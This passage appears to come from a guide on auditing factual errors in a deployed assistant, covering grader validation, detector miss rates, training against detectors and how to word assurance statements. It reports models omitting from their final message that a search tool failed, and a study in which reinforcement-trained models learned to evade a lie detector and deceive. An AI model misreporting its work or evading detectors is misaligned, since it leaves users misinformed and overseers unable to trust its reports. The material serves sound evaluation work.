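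Google DeepMind has published more about how it checked a grader, though for an older test. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) gives models a long document and a request, and counts a response as accurate only if the document supports all of it, so it measures faithfulness to the document rather than factuality. Three models from different developers judge each response, partly because a judge may favour its own developer's models. The researchers tried several prompts for the judges and kept the ones that produced the closest agreement with human ratings.

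OpenAI also measures false reports about a model's own work, which question sets like these don't cover. In one test, OpenAI gives the model a task that needs a search when the search tool isn't working, and counts how often the final message doesn't mention this, an omission like the missing May invoices. GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra.

These tests are useful for choosing a model, but they cannot replace the audit because they neither draw answers at random from the operator's own traffic nor include the operator's detectors.

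### Training a model against its detector

An operator may want to train the model to give fewer answers that a detector flags. This can improve the model, but it makes the detector a worse measure of how much the model has improved.

Suppose the operator of the invented assistant retrains it on flagged answers, and the training removes 90% of the false answers that at least one detector catches but none of those that both miss. The detectors now catch 44 false answers a day instead of 437, a tenfold drop, but customers still receive 63, as many as before. The joint miss rate has risen from 12.6% to 59%, although the detectors have not changed. The assistant has still improved, because it can now answer correctly in many cases where the system used to withhold the reply.

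The result is worse if the model learns to write false answers that the detectors pass. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this with lies, using a lie detector to help label which answers a model should learn to prefer. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own answers, some of the trained models evaded the detector and were deceptive more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough of the lies, or when the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. Training on a fixed set of example answers led to deception rates below 25% for detectors of realistic quality.

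So training against a detector doesn't always teach the model to evade it. The outcome depends heavily on the detector's miss rate, because training may reward any lie the detector misses. This study used deliberate lies in a constructed dataset. Ordinary factual errors are different, since the model may have no true answer to give instead. The retraining experiment by Rajput and colleagues is closer to that case, and there the judge's estimate of the error rate stayed far below the true rate.

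The operator can protect the audit by keeping some of its checks out of training. OpenAI does this when it tests whether Astra resists attempts to make it break its rules. Half of the attacks come from an attacking model that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data. OpenAI also built several of its alignment tests after training had finished. The operator could train on one detector's flags and hold the other detector back, but if the two share many errors, the second detector's results will also start to look better than they should. Holding back the labels from random audits is better. Once the operator trains on a set of audited answers, it needs new ones to measure the result.

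### Two statements of assurance

Here is a statement that the operator's evidence does not support:

> Two independent AI detectors verify every answer, so our assistant is free of hallucinations and 99.9% accurate.

The detectors use different methods, but nobody has shown that they are independent, because both can accept an error that comes from the same help page. An answer that passes them has also not been verified. Showing 99.9% accuracy would require about 3,000 sampled answers with no errors, and the audit found 23 errors. The claim "free of hallucinations" might be true under a narrow definition even on a day when 63 customers read something false.

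The wording can be more careful without being vague. When OpenAI revised the Astra card in September, it added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A statement about factual errors can set its limits in the same way. The audit in the running example would support this one:

> From 2 to 29 November 2026, our assistant sent customers about 229,000 answers that both of our detectors had passed. We drew 3,000 of these at random, and two trained reviewers checked each one against our terms of sale and other agreed sources. They found 23 that contained a false claim or a misleading omission. We estimate with 95% confidence that between 0.5% and 1.2% of the answers sent in that period contained an error that our reviewers could recognise. They could not settle another 12 answers, and counting those as errors would raise the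 range to 0.8–1.6%. Nineteen of the 23 errors came from an outdated help page, which we have since corrected, but we have not yet measured the effect. These figures apply to questions in English about our products and policies, and to the model, detectors and thresholds in use in November. We will repeat the audit before we change any of these.
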